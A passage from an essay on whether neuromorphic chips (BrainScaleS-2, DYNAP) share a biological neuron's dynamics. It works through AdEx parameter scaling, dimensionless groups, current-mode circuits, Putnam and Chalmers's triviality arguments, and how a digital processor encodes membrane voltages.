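| Rest $E_l$ and reset $V_r$ | −70.6 mV | 394 mV | 441 mV |
| Threshold $V_T$ | −50.4 mV | 596 mV | 744 mV |
| Slope $\Delta_T$ | 2 mV | 20 mV | 30 mV |
| Membrane time constant $\tau_m$ | 9.4 ms | 9.4 µs | 9.4 µs |
| Adaptation time constant $\tau_w$ | 144 ms | 144 µs | 144 µs |
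| Coupling $a$ | 4 nS | 35 nS | 35 nS |
| Jump $b$ | 80.5 pA | 7.1 nA | 10.6 nA |

These values lie within the ranges that Billaudelle and colleagues measured, although the coupling of 35 nanosiemens is barely within its range, and only if "microsiemens" in their paper is a misprint.

Brette and Gerstner end a spike when the voltage reaches 20 millivolts. With a factor of 10, that becomes 1.3 volts on the chip, but the chip's firing threshold goes no higher than 1.2 volts, the equivalent of 10 millivolts in the cell. They call the exact value "not critical" because changing it shifts a spike by only a fraction of a millisecond. In the ideal equation, the voltage rises from 10 to 20 millivolts in practically no time.

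No real cell or circuit could follow the equation up to 10 millivolts, where the exponential term reaches about 780 amperes in the cell and almost 70,000 on the chip. The silicon circuit's current levels off long before this. The chip can therefore match the model during the approach to a spike and the recovery after it, but not during the last part of the upstroke.

A user need not see these conversions. Electronic Visions' *Using the BrainScaleS system* describes a program for the older BrainScaleS-1 that translates a "biological" network description into a hardware configuration. A current tutorial, Electronic Visions' *Parameters of a Leaky-Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Model*, omits physical units for voltage and has students plot the membrane voltage in the raw numbers from the chip's converter.

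### The equations without units

Two conventions from the same laboratory thus put the same cell at different voltages on the chip. To find out what they have in common, it helps to remove the units from the AdEx equations. The voltage is measured from the threshold in steps of one slope, and time in membrane time constants:

$$v = \frac{V - V_T}{\Delta_T}, \qquad s = \frac{t}{\tau_m}$$

Substituting these turns the left-hand side of the membrane equation, $C\,dV/dt$, into $(C\Delta_T/\tau_m)\,dv/ds$. Since $\tau_m = C/g_l$, this equals $g_l\Delta_T\,dv/ds$. The product $g_l\Delta_T$ is a current, 60 picoamperes in the cell, and dividing the whole equation by it leaves

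$$\frac{dv}{ds} = -\left(v - \frac{E_l - V_T}{\Delta_T}\right) + e^{v} - \tilde{w} + \tilde{I}$$

where $\tilde{w}$ and $\tilde{I}$ are the adaptation current and the input as multiples of $g_l\Delta_T$. The same steps turn the adaptation equation into

$$\frac{\tau_w}{\tau_m}\frac{d\tilde{w}}{ds} = \frac{a}{g_l}\left(v - \frac{E_l - V_T}{\Delta_T}\right) - \tilde{w}$$

At a spike, $v$ jumps to $(V_r - V_T)/\Delta_T$ and $\tilde{w}$ increases by $b/(g_l\Delta_T)$. No volts, seconds or amperes are left, only dimensionless groups:

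| Group | Cell | Chip, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $(E_l - V_T)/\Delta_T$ | (−70.6 + 50.4)/2 = −10.1 | (394 − 596)/20 = −10.1 |
| $\tau_w/\tau_m$ | 144/9.37 = 15.4 | 144/9.37 = 15.4 |
| $a/g_l$ | 4/30 = 0.13 | 35.2/264 = 0.13 |
| $b/(g_l\Delta_T)$ | 80.5/60 = 1.34 | 7.08/5.27 = 1.34 |
| $(V_r - V_T)/\Delta_T$ | −10.1 | −10.1 |

With Dauer's factor of 15 the groups come out the same.

Touboul and Brette (2008), in *Dynamics and bifurcations of the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model*, reduce the equations further by absorbing the first group into the input current, because a lower resting value has the same effect as a constant current that holds the voltage down. Four of the original nine parameters remain. The other five correspond to choices of a unit and a zero for voltage, a unit and a zero for current, and a unit for time.

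The zero of current differs slightly from the rest, because a neuron with an input is physically different from one without. If zero input on the chip must represent zero input in the cell, the group equal to −10.1 stays in the list as a fifth.

### What a measurement can settle

The agreement in the table proves nothing by itself, because the conversion multiplies every voltage by the same factor and treats currents and times consistently, which guarantees equal ratios. But whether a circuit set to these targets actually has these ratios is a matter of fact.

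The group $a/g_l$ can be measured without converting the readings to volts. Dauer used a method from an earlier thesis by Laura Kriener. The experimenter applies a weak, steady current and records how far the membrane voltage shifts, once with adaptation disconnected and once with it connected. Adaptation opposes the shift and makes it smaller. The first shift divided by the second, minus one, equals $a/g_l$. If the converter's raw readings shift by 113 without adaptation and by 100 with it, $a/g_l$ is 0.13, as in the cell. Converting to volts would give the same result, because the offset drops out when readings are subtracted to get each shift, and the conversion factor cancels when one shift is divided by the other. The experimenter doesn't need to know anything about neurons to get this result.

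No affine conversion can change this result, just as none can change the damping ratio of the spring circuit. For the chip to stand for a cell with an $a/g_l$ of 0.5, the ratio of the two shifts would have to be 1.5. The shifts are 113 and 100, so an observer could get that ratio only by relabelling the readings one by one.

The groups also determine how a neuron begins to fire. Touboul and Brette showed that this depends on the product of $a/g_l$ and $\tau_w/\tau_m$. If the product is below 1, the neuron can fire at arbitrarily low rates when the input is just strong enough, but if it is above 1, the neuron jumps from silence to a minimum rate. The product is about 2 for Brette and Gerstner's cell, so a chip that could be made to fire at arbitrarily low rates would not share the cell's dynamics.

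Their formula also gives the steady current at which the resting state becomes unstable, about 10.5 times $g_l\Delta_T$. That is 0.63 nanoamperes in the cell and 55 nanoamperes on the chip with a voltage factor of 10. If a supposedly calibrated circuit stayed silent until 80 nanoamperes, its user would have to conclude that the calibration had failed. Under Dauer's convention, a reading close to 80 would be about right, but the measured slope would then have to be 30 millivolts instead of 20. The two conventions correspond to physically different circuit settings, and each can be checked.

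Changing the scale means changing the machine, as it does on the analog computer. Going from a factor of 10 to 15 requires a larger slope, a different threshold and larger injected currents. The offset comes closest to a pure convention, because adding the same voltage everywhere leaves the membrane equation unchanged. Kaiser and colleagues could therefore keep one voltage fixed in their experiments without losing any of the neuron's possible behaviours. But an offset of 5 volts would put the circuit far outside the range in which its transistors work.

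### A thousand times faster

The speed-up is also a physical difference. The chip's membrane capacitor is 114 times smaller than the cell's capacitance and its leak conductance is 8.8 times larger, so its time constant is 1,000 times shorter. Measuring time in other units would not change this ratio, because it is dimensionless. A single clock placed beside both would show that the chip finishes first.

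Pehle and colleagues describe a robot for which this mattered. A small network on the chip steered a light sensor across an illuminated surface, and its output spikes lasted about half a microsecond. Even after circuits had stretched these pulses, the motors had to respond within roughly 10 microseconds, so the builders used the kind of actuator that positions the head in a hard drive. An ordinary motor would have been too slow, and relabelling the time axis on a graph would not have changed that. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a network on BrainScaleS-1 ten thousand times faster than biology, covering more than a year of modelled time in 53 minutes.

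However, a chip has a speed-up only relative to the cell it models. The circuit in the table is a thousand times faster than a cell with a membrane time constant of 9.4 milliseconds. If somebody took it as a model of a slower cell, with constants of 94 milliseconds and 1.44 seconds, the same voltages at the same times would represent a ten-thousandfold speed-up. The group calls the speed adjustable, and Electronic Visions' *About the BrainScaleS hardware* gives a speed-up between a thousand and a hundred thousand for the older system, depending on the configuration. The choice of cell is part of the label, which an observer supplies. Once the cell is chosen, the speed-up can be determined by measuring the cell and the circuit.

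BrainScaleS-2 does not run at a neuron's speed, so it lacks a neuron's dynamics if those dynamics include absolute speed. Someone who thinks absolute speed matters, because a neuron has to keep pace with a body, therefore has a reason that doesn't depend on Searle to disagree with the chip's defender.

### Adaptation, nodes and noise

The chip stores the model's adaptation current $w$ as a voltage. Electronic Visions' *Complex Neuron Dynamics with a Silicon Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Neuron* describes the circuit as two coupled leaky integrators and warns that its parameters don't always correspond one to one to the model's.

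But the amplifier that feeds the current to the membrane also fixes the factor that converts this voltage to a current, so nobody has to decree that the voltage counts as one. The amplifier is a second, roughly twelve times stronger output of the device that sets the adaptation time constant. If a user doubles $\tau_w$ by weakening that device, the same stored voltage produces half the current, and an observer who kept the old factor would get the membrane's behaviour wrong. The relation between stored voltage and current is again affine. In the model, $w$ doesn't stand for one thing in a cell. Touboul and Brette mention potassium channels and a neighbouring piece of the cell's branches as possible interpretations.

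The chip also departs from the model, less visibly, in its resting value. Both AdEx equations use the same $E_l$, but the chip has separate reference voltages for the leak and for adaptation, and its amplifiers add small errors. If the two references differ by 10 millivolts, the circuit in the table receives an unwanted constant current of about 0.35 nanoamperes. This is small compared with the 55 nanoamperes needed for firing, but strictly speaking the circuit then follows an equation with one more parameter than AdEx.

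Someone must also say which of the circuit's two capacitors represents the membrane, since no marking on the silicon identifies it. A technician who knew the AdEx equations could work it out. Only one capacitor receives an exponentially growing current and returns to a fixed voltage at each spike. The other's voltage changes by a step and then drifts back. The equations don't fit if the roles are swapped, so they allow only one assignment for these two capacitors.

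The case is harder if another point in the circuit shows the same voltage, such as a pin to which an amplifier copies the membrane voltage for measurement. The trace at the pin has the same groups as the trace at the capacitor, so we could not tell them apart from a recording. We could tell them apart by intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing how the rest of the system responds. If a technician holds the capacitor at 500 millivolts, the neuron stops firing and its adaptation current settles at about 3.7 nanoamperes. The neuron continues as before if the technician holds the pin at that voltage instead. The capacitor is therefore the part whose voltage affects what happens next, as $V$ does in the equations.

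Even so, "membrane" remains a label for the capacitor, and the observer still chooses which variables to track. Someone interested in heat would track the chip's temperature instead, and their description of the same silicon would be just as true.

Finally, the circuit is noisy, whereas the AdEx equations allow only one outcome for fixed parameters and a fixed input. Kaiser and colleagues ran one configuration of their neuron 100 times and got two spikes in 76 runs and one spike in the other 24. They had chosen a case where the estimated settings had failed to reproduce the target, and most configurations were presumably steadier. But in their main example too, the spike times drifted apart as the run went on.

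So a real circuit obeys the equations only approximately, and people have to decide how close is close enough. Bishop and Nasuto could add this to their list of decisions that the physics does not determine. An engineer who wants the right firing pattern may accept a deviation that would make the circuit useless to one who needs exact spike times. But both would have to run the chip to find out how often the second spike fails to appear.

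## Current-mode neurons and a discharging capacitor: which mappings count

On BrainScaleS-2, a user converts the capacitor's voltage into a cell's voltage with an affine map, multiplying by one constant and adding another. On the DYNAP chips from Zurich, a current represents the cell's membrane voltage and grows exponentially with the voltage on the neuron's capacitor, so applying an affine map to the capacitor's voltage would give the wrong value for the cell's voltage.

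This is a problem for the claim that chip and neuron share their dynamics, because the argument for it has relied on ratios that no affine map can change. If engineers may use an exponential conversion when they need one, it is unclear why others may not use a stranger curve. With a free choice of curve, even a capacitor discharging through a resistor can be made to match a neuron approaching a spike.

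### A current in place of a voltage

The Zurich engineers run many of their transistors in the low-current regime that BrainScaleS-2 uses for its exponential term. In this *subthreshold* regime, the current through a transistor depends on its gate voltage $V$ according to

$$I = I_0\,e^{\kappa V/U_T}$$

Here $I_0$ is a tiny constant current, $U_T$ is the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature), and $\kappa$ is a property of the transistor, typically around 0.65. With these values, every extra 40 millivolts multiplies the current by about 2.7. Chicca, Stefanini and colleagues (2014) explain in *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* that currents this small are useful because they take tens of milliseconds to charge even a small capacitor, so the neurons can run at the speed of biological ones.

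The heart of the neuron is a circuit called the differential-pair integrator. Its capacitor's voltage $V$ controls an output transistor, which passes the current $I_{mem}$. Chicca and colleagues derive the circuit's equation from the exponential law and the rule that currents meeting at a point must balance. Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DYNAP-SE2*, use an equivalent form for a chip with 1,024 neurons:

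$$\tau\frac{dI_{mem}}{dt} + I_{mem} = \frac{I_{in}}{I_\tau}\cdot\frac{I_g\,I_{mem}}{I_g+I_{mem}}, \qquad \tau=\frac{C\,U_T}{\kappa I_\tau}$$

$I_{in}$ is the input, and the user sets the leak current $I_\tau$ and the gain current $I_g$. When $I_{mem}$ is much larger than $I_g$, the last fraction is nearly equal to $I_g$, and the equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dI_{mem}}{dt} = -I_{mem} + \frac{I_g}{I_\tau}I_{in}$$

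This is the equation of a leaky membrane, with a leak proportional to the variable itself. Chicca and colleagues add adaptation and a feedback term that produces the spike, and they take $I_{mem}$ to represent the neuron's membrane potential. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* (2021) treats the resulting circuit as an AdEx neuron. The feedback term is the doubtful part of that description. Chicca and colleagues cite measurements that an exponential function of $I_{mem}$ could fit, but Richter and colleagues describe a feedback current proportional to $I_{mem}$. If it were strictly proportional, the term would grow as the square of $I_{mem}$ rather than exponentially.

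The exponential law also turns the general equation into one for the capacitor's voltage:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I_{in}\,\frac{I_g}{I_g+I_{mem}} - I_\tau$$

The leak is now constant, so without input $I_{mem}$ decays exponentially while $V$ falls linearly. Richter and colleagues point out both curves, although their printed equation for the falling voltage is missing its minus sign.

How long a neuron appears to hold a memory depends on which variable one chooses. Richter and colleagues found that the voltage can fall as slowly as 108 millivolts per second, and they conclude that a neuron can hold a "memory" for up to about five seconds, which is roughly how long the voltage takes to fall by half a volt. But $I_{mem}$, which stands for the membrane voltage, shrinks to 37 percent of its value about every 0.4 seconds, so after five seconds it is hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

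Suppose a user applies an affine map to the current, so that 10 picoamperes stands for −70 millivolts in the cell, 30 for −60 and 50 for −50. The capacitor's voltage changes by about 44 millivolts as the current goes from 10 to 30 picoamperes, but by only another 20 as it goes from 30 to 50. A user who instead applied an affine map to the capacitor's voltage, matched at the same endpoints, would read −56 where the cell is at −60. This mistake is easy to make because the chip's monitoring pin shows the voltage, not the current.

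The conversion between the capacitor's voltage and the cell's is exponential in one direction and logarithmic in the other, but this curve is physical rather than chosen by the user. A transistor on the chip converts the capacitor's voltage into the current $I_{mem}$, and the constants in the law it follows are properties of the silicon and its temperature. The map from $I_{mem}$ to the cell's voltage is still affine.

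The engineers do not always choose the current as the membrane variable. In *Firing proprieties of an adaptive analog VLSI neuron*, Ben-Dayan Rubin, Chicca and Indiveri use the capacitor's voltage instead, for an earlier Zurich circuit whose capacitor adds up the input current directly. The linear equation for $I_{mem}$ also holds only under certain conditions. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) requires the input current to exceed the leak current, and *A 0.5-V Linear Neuromorphic Voltage-to-Spike Encoder Using a Bulk-Driven Transconductor* (2026) keeps the membrane current between two limits to allow a linear approximation.

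### Making a capacitor look like a neuron

A charged capacitor connected to a resistor loses its voltage according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\frac{V}{\tau}$$

Instead of $V$, an observer could track $u=-\ln(V/V_0)$, where $V_0$ is the starting voltage. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

This change of variable turns the decaying curve into a straight line, so the capacitor acts as a clock. The same method works for any equation $dx/dt=F(x)$ on a stretch where $F$ is never zero. The new variable is $T(x)=\int dx/F(x)$, the time the system needs to reach $x$, and it grows at a rate of exactly 1. Once an observer has described two systems this way, both look like clocks, so a mapping from one to the other only has to match their readings.

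Take the upstroke of a spike. In the AdEx equation without units, the exponential term alone gives $dv/ds=e^v$, where $v$ is the distance above the soft threshold in steps of one slope. If time on the capacitor runs in units of $\tau$, the mapping

$$v = -\ln\bigl(1-\ln(V_0/V)\bigr)$$

makes the draining capacitor satisfy that equation exactly. For a capacitor that starts at 1 volt, and with the threshold of −50.4 millivolts and slope of 2 millivolts from Brette and Gerstner's cell, the readings are:

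| Capacitor | Time, in units of $\tau$ | $v$ | Cell's membrane voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 V | 0 | 0 | −50.4 mV |
| 0.50 V | 0.69 | 1.18 | −48.0 mV |
| 0.40 V | 0.92 | 2.48 | −45.4 mV |
| 0.37 V | 0.99 | 5.16 | −40.1 mV |

Under this mapping, the "membrane voltage" rises without limit as the capacitor's voltage falls toward 37 percent of its starting value, so an ordinary capacitor fires a spike after one time constant.

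The *straightening theorem* extends this to any number of variables. If a smooth flow is not at rest at some point, then smooth coordinates exist around that point in which

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=1, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt}=\dots=\frac{du_n}{dt}=0$$

These coordinates are defined using a small surface that cuts across the flow. Every nearby state lies on a trajectory that crosses the surface, so the state can be identified by where its trajectory crosses and the time since the crossing, which is negative for states before it. Along a trajectory, the crossing point stays the same and the time increases at a rate of 1. The theorem covers AdEx's two variables between spikes as well as the capacitor's one.

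The theorem holds only locally, however. A smooth one-to-one change of variable with a smooth inverse multiplies a speed by some nonzero factor, so it cannot set a resting system in motion or bring a moving one to rest. It also preserves the rate at which a system returns to a resting state or escapes from one. The capacitor has one resting state, at 0 volts. With no input and with adaptation left out, Brette and Gerstner's cell has a stable resting state at about −70.5 millivolts and an unstable one near −45.3 millivolts, above which it fires. It escapes from the unstable state about 12 times as fast as it returns to the stable one. No such change of variable, applied to the capacitor's whole range, can reproduce the cell's two resting states and their rates.

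But this only partly helps the case that the chip computes independently of an observer. Under a strong steady input, the neuron has no resting state between its reset and its next spike, so an observer can choose a mapping that straightens its whole trajectory between the two.

### Putnam's theorem and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam used a similar freedom against digital computation in his 1988 theorem that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose the system is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and the automaton alternates between states A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. Putnam defines a physical state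 $a$ as being in any of the total states the rock passes through during the odd minutes, and $b$ as being in any of those from the even minutes. Pairing $a$ with A and $b$ with B makes the rock run through ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind.

Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, mentions an older example from Ian Hinckfuss, in which a pail of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person if someone sorts its states in the right way.

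Philosophers have extended the argument to differential equations. Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, pair each moment in the history of any process that never repeats itself with a point on the trajectory of any dynamical system. They need to know the trajectory beforehand, which they regard as a limit only on what people can find out. But this requirement also affects what the physical process contributes. In the capacitor example, the inner logarithm only turns the capacitor's voltage into a clock reading, and the outer one comes from solving the neuron's equation. The capacitor only marks the passing of time, which a burning candle could also do.

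Chalmers replies to Putnam that an automaton's rule has to hold reliably and cover all of the automaton's states, including those that never come up in a given run. The rock meets neither requirement. If the weather had been different at 12:03, the rock would have gone into some state that Putnam's grouping doesn't mention. And if the automaton has further states C and D, with a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

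Chalmers then shows that repairing this takes only a clock that runs reliably and a dial that stays where it is set. The clock goes through a dependable sequence of states, and each position of the dial provides another copy of that sequence for the states that did not come up. A system with both parts implements every finite automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, and he moves on to automata with inputs.

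Schweizer and Jablonski build the continuous counterpart, a clock with one slider for each variable. The sliders are set to the starting state, and the clock's reading gives a point on the trajectory from that state. This is the straightening theorem applied in reverse, since a straightened flow has one coordinate that advances steadily and others that stay fixed. Their mapping can also send many physical states to one model state, so it can handle a neuron at rest by mapping every reading of the running clock to the same resting voltage. For an undisturbed neuron, then, counterfactuals about other starting states do not block the triviality argument.

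An automaton with inputs is harder to map onto a clock, because its next state depends on the input as well as the present state, while the clock would advance in the same way whatever the input. Chalmers gets around this too, by having the system keep a complete record of its inputs. Each input history then leads to a different physical state, and a mapping can assign to that state whatever state the automaton would have reached. With a dial and a recorder attached, a device that always outputs zero counts as one that tests whether each input is prime and outputs zero either way. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it for simple automata.

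A capacitor keeps no record of how it reached its present voltage. It may drain from 1 volt to 0.5, or it may drain from 1 volt to 0.4 and receive a pulse that lifts it back to 0.5. Its state afterwards is the same either way, so any mapping has to treat the two histories alike from then on.

Chalmers finally proposes requiring that the separate parts of a model's state correspond to separate regions of the physical system, and that each part respond correctly to every combination of the others' states. A false implementation would then have to copy the whole state into every part at every step. He calculates that with three parts, such an implementation would grow by a factor of about $5\times10^{47}$ in 100 steps. The requirement also rules out counting the clock with sliders as an AdEx neuron, because an observer would have to read both the membrane voltage and the adaptation current from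 the clock and all the sliders together. BrainScaleS-2 meets the requirement because it has a separate capacitor for each of these two variables. However, Chalmers wrote about machines with discrete states, and left open whether such machines capture everything that matters in a continuous one.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreats to the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states from one particular run. This may be enough to cause trouble for theories of consciousness, because it is odd to suppose that somebody's experience depends on connections that stay idle. But a neuron equation covers every voltage and every input in its range. A loudspeaker playing back a recording of a neuron produces the right trace without satisfying the equation, because current pushed into its terminals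 doesn't change the recording.

Defenders of computation generally concede that the triviality arguments defeat the simplest theory, on which a system computes if its states can be matched to those of a computation. They respond by adding conditions, and for a continuous circuit even a very small one rules out many of the trivial mappings.

### What an input adds

Let the circuit receive a current $I$, as a neuron does from an experimenter's electrode:

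$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = F(V) + I$$

Suppose an observer relabels the voltage with a new variable $U$, so that $V=g(U)$ for some smooth one-to-one function $g$. Then $dV/dt=g'(U)\,dU/dt$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \frac{F(g(U))}{C\,g'(U)} + \frac{I}{C\,g'(U)}$$

A given pulse of charge shifts $V$ by the same amount whatever the value of $V$ in the original equation, but in the new one it shifts $U$ by an amount that depends on $g'(U)$. The shift is the same for every $U$ only if $g'$ is constant, that is, if $g$ is affine.

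A technician can test the capacitor that somebody has relabelled as a clock by applying a brief pulse that adds 0.1 volts. When the capacitor is at 1 volt, the pulse sets the clock back by $\ln(1.1)$, or 0.095 time constants. At 0.2 volts, it sets the clock back by $\ln(1.5)$, or 0.405 time constants. A clock that simply added up its input would go back by the same amount both times.

The discharging capacitor matches the AdEx equation even less well. In that equation, a small pulse of charge changes the membrane voltage by the same amount, whatever its starting level. Under the mapping in the table, a small pulse changes $v$ 6.5 times as much at 0.5 volts as at 1 volt, and 30 times as much at 0.4 volts.

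Almost any circuit with one variable has a labelling of its states that gives an input a constant effect, so constant gain alone does not make a circuit a neuron. That labelling is unique apart from its unit and zero. Once the observer has adopted it, the rest of the equation can be measured. For a capacitor with a resistor, the variable is the ordinary voltage, and the leak is a straight line through zero. An exponential neuron's current curves upward above threshold, and no change of unit or zero can make the straight line match that curve.

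Below its firing threshold, a neuron model with only a leak obeys exactly the equation of a capacitor with a resistor. This match doesn't depend on how an observer labels the variables, because a passive stretch of membrane does store charge and leak it. Many ordinary things obey the same equation, so a defender of intrinsic dynamics has to accept that it takes little to share this much with a neuron.

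The test also explains the Zurich engineers' choice of variable. In the differential-pair integrator, the input's effect on $V$ shrinks as $I_{mem}$ grows. Working out which variable responds evenly gives

$$U = V + \frac{U_T}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{I_{mem}}{I_g}, \qquad C\frac{dU}{dt} = I_{in} - I_\tau\left(1+\frac{I_{mem}}{I_g}\right)$$

If $I_{mem}$ is much larger than $I_g$, its term dominates any change in $U$, so $U$ is practically an affine function of the current. If $I_{mem}$ is much smaller, $U$ is practically the capacitor's voltage. Richter and colleagues recorded both cases with the same constant input. At a low gain setting, the voltage on the pin rose roughly logarithmically to the threshold, and at a high setting it rose linearly. The gain setting therefore determines whether the current or the voltage adds up the input, and an engineer can be wrong about which one does.

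With two variables, injecting current only into the membrane leaves non-affine mappings possible. An observer could replace $v$ with, say, $v+w^2$ and still find that the input has a constant effect on it. To rule these mappings out, the experimenter also has to inject charge at the capacitor that holds the adaptation variable, $w$. If pulses at each capacitor have constant effects on both new variables, the mapping must be affine. BrainScaleS-2 delivers such a pulse to its second capacitor at every spike, to produce the jump $b$.

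### Re-mapping the inputs

In the derivation, the observer may relabel the states but not the input. A *trivialist* (someone who defends the triviality argument) can object that this restriction is arbitrary, because if a voltage may stand for anything the observer likes, a current may too.

Suppose first that the trivialist chooses a fixed rule, however curved, by which a physical current $I$ stands for a model input $h(I)$. After relabelling, the circuit obeys an equation of the form $dU/dt=A(U)+B(U)\,I$. The trivialist wants this to equal $\Phi(U)+h(I)$ for every state and every current, so that the model input simply adds on. A small change in $I$ must have the same effect on both expressions, which requires

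$$B(U) = h'(I)$$

The left side depends only on the state and the right side only on the current, so they can be equal throughout only if both are constant. So $h$ is affine, and the mapping of the states is again affine. Allowing a nonlinear mapping of the inputs therefore doesn't help the trivialist.

A rule that changes with the state does work. If the model input is defined as $J=I/(C\,g'(U))$, it adds exactly for any $g$. But then nobody can tell what input a current represents without knowing the state of the circuit that receives it. In the table's example, a pulse that arrives when the capacitor is at 0.5 volts would count as 6.5 times as large an input as an identical pulse at 1 volt. In a network, a spike sent to ten neurons over connections of equal strength would count as ten different inputs if the neurons were in ten different states.

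An engineer could build the rule into hardware by adding a circuit that measures the capacitor's voltage and adjusts the current before it reaches the capacitor. That device would really respond evenly in the new variable, but it would be a different device, with extra transistors that a technician could check for.

According to Chalmers, Putnam accepted that people cannot map a system's inputs and outputs arbitrarily, but he attributed the restrictions to "our purposes". That gives the trivialist another way to argue that computation is relative to an observer.

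### Are simple mappings just a preference?

A trivialist may object that insisting on a fixed rule for inputs expresses a preference for tidy descriptions over untidy ones, and that a preference belongs to an observer. Chalmers also doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out the untidy ones, so he does not object to Putnam's odd groupings as such. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, accepts that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling, but argues that there can be good grounds for using one labelling and that, once it is in place, claims about the system are far from trivial. Schweizer and Jablonski replace the distinction between true and false implementations with one between useful and useless ones. They compare a computer to a table, which has to meet objective criteria even though people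 made up the category.

The current needed to hold the system at a given state rules out the capacitor, even without a preference for simplicity. With a resistor of 1 megohm, the capacitor in the table needs 1 microampere to stay at 1 volt, 0.5 at 0.5 volts and 0.4 at 0.4 volts. If these are the neuron's three states, the neuron's equation requires the holding currents to be in the ratio 1 to 3.3 to 12. The measured currents fall where the equation requires them to rise, and renaming the states doesn't change the measurements. A nonlinear rule for the currents could fit these three values, but it would give wrong predictions at other currents, because no fixed rule works for all of them.

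The trivialist can still translate the states, the inputs and even the rule for combining two inputs all at once. People who worked with slide rules did something similar when they added logarithms instead of multiplying numbers. But a translation that preserves every relation between states and inputs only changes the notation and doesn't turn a capacitor into a neuron. A translation that omits some relations can make a capacitor look like a neuron, but an experiment can then expose the difference. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, also rely on interventions to separate labels from organisation.

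Voltage and current are real physical quantities and $-\ln(1-\ln(V_0/V))$ arguably is not, which partly settles which mappings count. Even *Trivialisation Argument Against Dynamical Hypothesis*, which extends Putnam's argument to dynamical theories of the mind, allows that satisfying an equation may be non-trivial for "primitive physical magnitudes". It objects that the variables in models of cognition are not of this kind. A model of somebody wavering between two options is open to that objection, but the membrane equation is much less so, because it concerns a voltage in the cell and a voltage or a current on the chip.

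But measurability alone does not determine which variable should be matched to the membrane. The energy stored in a capacitor, $\tfrac12CV^2$, is as real as its voltage and also decays exponentially, but twice as fast. An engineer who tracked the energy would therefore find a time constant half as long and different values for the dimensionless groups. The voltage is the better match, again because of how it responds to input. A given pulse of charge changes the voltage by the same amount whatever its starting value, but adds more energy to a full capacitor than to a nearly empty one.

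An experimenter also cannot separate two quantities that the physics ties together. By holding BrainScaleS-2's capacitor at a fixed voltage, the technician could distinguish it from the monitoring pin. In the Zurich neuron, however, setting the capacitor's voltage also sets $I_{mem}$, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two really drives the neuron.

People also choose to compare responses to injected current, a choice that no meter reading could have settled. Once they ask whether anything in the circuit adds up its input and leaks in proportion to what it holds, the answer depends on the chip's settings. At low gain, $I_{mem}$ does so to a good approximation. At high gain, the capacitor's voltage adds up the input, but its leak is constant. At intermediate gain, the even-handed variable $U$ has a leak that is neither constant nor proportional, so no smooth relabelling of the states,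 combined with a fixed rule for the inputs, will turn the circuit's equation into a leaky neuron's.

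## The same neuron equation run on a digital processor

A digital processor running the AdEx equations stores the neuron's membrane voltage and adaptation current as numbers in memory, and a program updates both at every time step. No part of the processor needs to collect and leak charge as a membrane does. People chose the encoding that represents these numbers as bits, so how far the digital case differs from the analog one depends on how much of that encoding the hardware determines.

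### One update step

Take Brette and Gerstner's cell at a moment when its membrane is at −64 millivolts, its adaptation current is 20 picoamperes and an electrode supplies 500 picoamperes. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the processor does roughly the following:

1. It copies −64 and 20 from memory into its registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits.
2. It calculates the leak, −30 × (−64 + 70.6) = −198 picoamperes.
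3. It calculates the exponential term, 30 × 2 × e^(−6.8), or about 0.07 picoamperes, using a table or a series of multiplications and additions.
4. It adds up the currents: −198 + 0.07 − 20 + 500 = 282.07 picoamperes.
5. It divides by the capacitance of 281 picofarads and multiplies by the time step, which gives a change of 0.1004 millivolts.
6. It writes −63.8996 over the old voltage, and 20.004 over the old adaptation current.
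7. It checks whether the voltage has crossed the firing threshold. If so, it writes the reset value instead and adds the jump $b$ to the adaptation current.

The memory cells that hold the voltage keep the code for −64 during the first five steps, while the processor stores intermediate results elsewhere. The cells then switch to the code for the new value.

### The code for −64 millivolts

Programs commonly store such a voltage as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign $s$, eight bits give an exponent $E$, and 23 bits give a fraction $F$. The stored value is

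$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1+\frac{F}{2^{23}}\right)$$

For −64, the sign bit is 1, the exponent is 133 and the fraction is 0. The next number closer to zero in this code is about −63.999996, which has a smaller exponent and the largest possible fraction.

| Modelled voltage | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −64 mV | 1 | 10000101 | 00000000000000000000000 | 4 |
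| −63.999996 mV | 1 | 10000100 | 11111111111111111111111 | 26 |
| −32 mV | 1 | 10000100 | 00000000000000000000000 | 3 |
| +64 mV | 0 | 10000101 | 00000000000000000000000 | 3 |

The first two voltages differ by about 4 nanovolts, which a net current of 0.011 picoamperes would produce in one time step. That difference flips 24 of the 32 bits, while going from −64 to −32 millivolts, a change eight million times as large, flips only one bit.

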